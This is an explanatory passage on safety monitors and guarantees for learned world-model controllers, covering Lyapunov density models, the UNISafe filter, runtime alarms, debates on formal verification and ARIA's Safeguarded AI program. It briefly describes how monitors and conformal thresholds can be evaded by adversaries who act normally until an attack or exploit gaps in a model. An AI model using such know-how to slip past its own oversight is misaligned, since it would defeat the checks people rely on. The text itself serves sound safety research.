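To compute G, they start with −log P and repeatedly apply

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), minimum over a′ of G(s′, a′)},

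where s′ is the next state. This spreads the warning backward from a dead end to the actions that lead there.

How much of the data region a system can stay in depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outward unless a controller pushes it back. The system could stay in only a small part of the densest region when the data came from random actions, but in most of that region when they came from a noisy stabilizing controller. Logs for a monitor should therefore include recoveries as well as varied behavior.

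The constraint was tested on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose blood sugar the controller had to regulate. On each task, it gave better median performance over five training runs than a plain density check, an ensemble check or no constraint. Performance also depended on the threshold. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, reached its goal with a medium one and stood still with a strict one.

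The guarantee is about data density, and Kang and colleagues note that a model can be wrong even where data are plentiful. It also assumes deterministic dynamics. If randomness gives the system a 0.01% chance of leaving the safe set at each step, the chance that it leaves within 30 steps is about 0.3%, and over unlimited time it is certain to leave.

Learning G also weakens the guarantee, because the method usually discounts later steps. With a discount factor of γ and no other errors, the guaranteed density after t steps falls from c to c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. For γ = 0.99 and c = 1%, it falls to about 0.0003% after 100 steps.

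### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues, whose simulated car jumped to safety in the model's predictions, built UNISafe, a complete monitor and fallback for robots with cameras. It adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to the world model's latent state and treats high uncertainty as a failure.

They first train a classifier on labeled images. Its output ℓ(z) is positive if latent state z looks safe and negative if it shows a known failure, such as a toppled block. An ensemble supplies u, the epistemic uncertainty about the step that led to z, and conformal prediction on held-out runs sets a threshold τ for it. The safety margin is

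m = min{ℓ(z), κ(τ − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognizes a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

*Reachability analysis* then determines from which states the robot can still avoid a negative margin. It computes a safety value

V = (1 − γ) · m + γ · min{m, maximum over actions of V at the next state}.

For γ close to 1, V is the worst margin on the safest available path. If the margins on that path are 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, V is close to −0.1, and the later rise to 0.4 does not change that. A negative V means that the robot will fail or enter unfamiliar territory whatever it does. The same calculation also gives the fallback policy, which always takes the action that leads to the state with the highest V.

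UNISafe learns both V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to fail in reality. During operation, the filter predicts the next latent state for each action that the task policy proposes. If V at that state is at or below a small margin, the filter substitutes the fallback action. MOReL's extra state also treats unfamiliar behavior as failure, but it only lowers a policy's score, whereas UNISafe overrides the action and tries to steer the robot back.

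In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe runs of the task policy. The table shows some of the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| COMBO's penalty on values | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
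| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, with total instead of epistemic uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Treating unfamiliar states as failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, far more than chance would explain. A version that used total uncertainty failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe's failure rate as the lowest. The total-uncertainty version also left 28% of runs unfinished, because it reacted to ordinary randomness as well as to missing data.

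In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. The researchers trained the model on 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. A person then steered the arm by remote control. UNISafe allowed careful pulling and tilting but intervened when the person made erratic movements.

The researchers also replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that recognized only known failures. However, replayed actions don't respond to interventions as a person would. Because all 50 original runs had ended in collapse, the replay also doesn't measure how often UNISafe interferes with safe behavior.

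A failure rate of 20% is useful progress for a robot but far from a certificate of 0.6%. Seo and colleagues say their statistical guarantee covers only the uncertainty threshold, not the whole system. They also assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and no unknown disturbance occurs. V comes from a learned model, so UNISafe would let the cart into the warehouse's fast aisle if every member of the ensemble made the same wrong prediction.

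UNISafe and Lyapunov density models both score an action by the worst moment on the best path that follows it. UNISafe also uses labeled failures and works from camera images on a real robot. Kang and colleagues prove more about Lyapunov density models, but only for systems without randomness.

### Late alarms and states with no way back

A monitor fails if it misses an exit or if the fallback can't prevent the harm. Suppose a policy would leave the known region in 3% of runs, the monitor gives a timely alarm in 95% of those, and the fallback then succeeds 98% of the time. The remaining exit rate is

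3% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.2%,

which is the figure in the certificate above. If the detection rate fell to 43%, as it did for the simulated car's unsafe states when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold, the exit rate would be 1.7% and the total bound 2.1%.

The conformal threshold limits only false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee any detection rate. If a developer defines the known region as everything that scores below the detector's threshold, no exit can go undetected, by definition. But the verifier must then show that the model's error is at most 0.01% throughout that region.

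False alarms also carry some risk. If they trigger the fallback in 5% of runs, and the fallback causes harm in 0.5% of its uses, false alarms add 0.025 percentage points to the harm rate.

Some states have no safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in midair, and a robot holding a block halfway out of a tower may topple the tower by letting go. The monitor must therefore act while a return is still possible. The cart needs 1.6 meters to stop from full speed, so at that speed the monitor must act at least 1.6 meters before the edge of the known region. If the policy enters a state with no known return, the certificate must count this as an exit, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

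### Whether adequate models are possible

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that guarantees of this kind can cover the threats that matter most. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance rover's onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about its landing on Mars. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. Since about half of these missions have failed, removing all software risk would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

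Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of the world over short periods. He considers most serious AI threats too complex to model because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, simulating a single minimal cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of research. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues that biology is too poorly understood for the proposed proofs about DNA.

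Martinez Suñe replies that the framework aims for a quantified limit on harm, not a failure rate of zero, so Dickson attacks a claim it doesn't make. That correction is fair, and the 0.6% above is such a limit. But it doesn't resolve Dickson's doubts about the model, because the 0.6% also depends on the error limit of 0.01%.

Ammann, who now directs a government research program on guaranteed safety, answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is a *conservative over-approximation*, which includes everything that can happen and some things that can't. For quantities nobody can predict, the model can use *nondeterminism*, allowing a range of behavior without assigning probabilities within it.

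The certificate above holds under stated conditions, and the runtime monitor checks some of them. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The commenter supports runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. This objection to monitoring applies only if the guarantee is unconditional.

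Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. A version number doesn't help a buyer who can't inspect the system, and he expects continuous physical inspection would be necessary. Ammann's program thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists the same question among its open problems.

### People and adversaries who react

The proponents' replies are easiest to assess when people respond to the policy. In the warehouse, someone might be in the fast aisle on 1% of logged trips. Once workers learn that the carts always brake for them, they may start to cut across, raising the share to perhaps 10%. The old logs could not have shown this increase because the new policy caused it.

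A nondeterministic model handles this case well. Suppose the model allows a person to move in any direction at up to 2 meters per second, for any reason. A cart traveling at 2 meters per second takes 1.6 seconds and 1.6 meters to stop, during which a person can cover 3.2 meters. The cart is therefore safe at full speed if everyone is at least 4.8 meters away, and at half speed if everyone is at least 2 meters away. This holds even for careless workers and for someone who wants to be hit. The specification has to exclude collisions with a stationary cart, since anyone can walk into one. The drawback is that the cart may have to move very slowly in an aisle where people can step out from between the shelves.

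A runtime monitor can detect the workers' gradual change. The monitor could raise an alarm when someone is in the aisle on at least five of 100 trips. It would then give a false alarm in about 0.3% of 100-trip batches at the old rate and detect the new rate 98% of the time. An adversary can defeat this check by behaving normally until the attack. The conformal threshold also fails against an adversary, who can choose inputs unlike the calibration runs.

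An over-approximation can also leave out a way for an adversary to cause harm. To certify that a virus can't infect people, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a conservative model. But Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also cause harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell's DNA, which the check wouldn't cover. An adversary would look for such omissions, much as an optimizer finds errors in a learned model.

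Another reply is to certify a system only for a short period. In a passage that Ammann quotes, the framework paper suggests the system should shut down or switch to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again when the period ends. This gives the verifier a chance to notice that people have changed their behavior. It doesn't help against harm that begins within the period and appears later, unless the specification also requires the system to end each period in a recoverable state.

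Refusing to deploy a system when the bound is too loose works against any adversary, but it can rule out the whole application. There is no physical limit, like a maximum walking speed, on what a person may do after reading a chatbot's answer. A nondeterministic model would have to allow almost any reaction, so the bound on harm would be close to 100%. Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work that leaves, but nobody in the exchange gives a figure.

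### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The largest attempt to answer the question in practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In early 2024, the program originally planned to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, with a verified "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. In April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects aims to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where operators have not used reinforcement learning because it lacks safety guarantees.

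ARIA has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's founding director, David Dalrymple, explains that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann's thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

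ARIA also canceled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems, although first-phase projects may finish, according to its program page, *Safeguarded AI*. One first-phase team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. The page reports no physical system operating under a quantitative guarantee from a learned world model. The program is due to end in late 2027, and the thesis still lists a certified combination of controller, monitor and backup among its possible applications.

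The new focus is cybersecurity. In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. Applicants must state the threat model and the assumptions, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

HACMS, an earlier US military research program, gives some reason for optimism about this. Ammann's thesis reports that the program's verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs concerned program code, whose behavior people can define exactly, so the verifiers did not have to learn a model of it from logs. That success would show that proofs can hold up against adversaries, but not whether a proof can be based on a world model fitted to past behavior.
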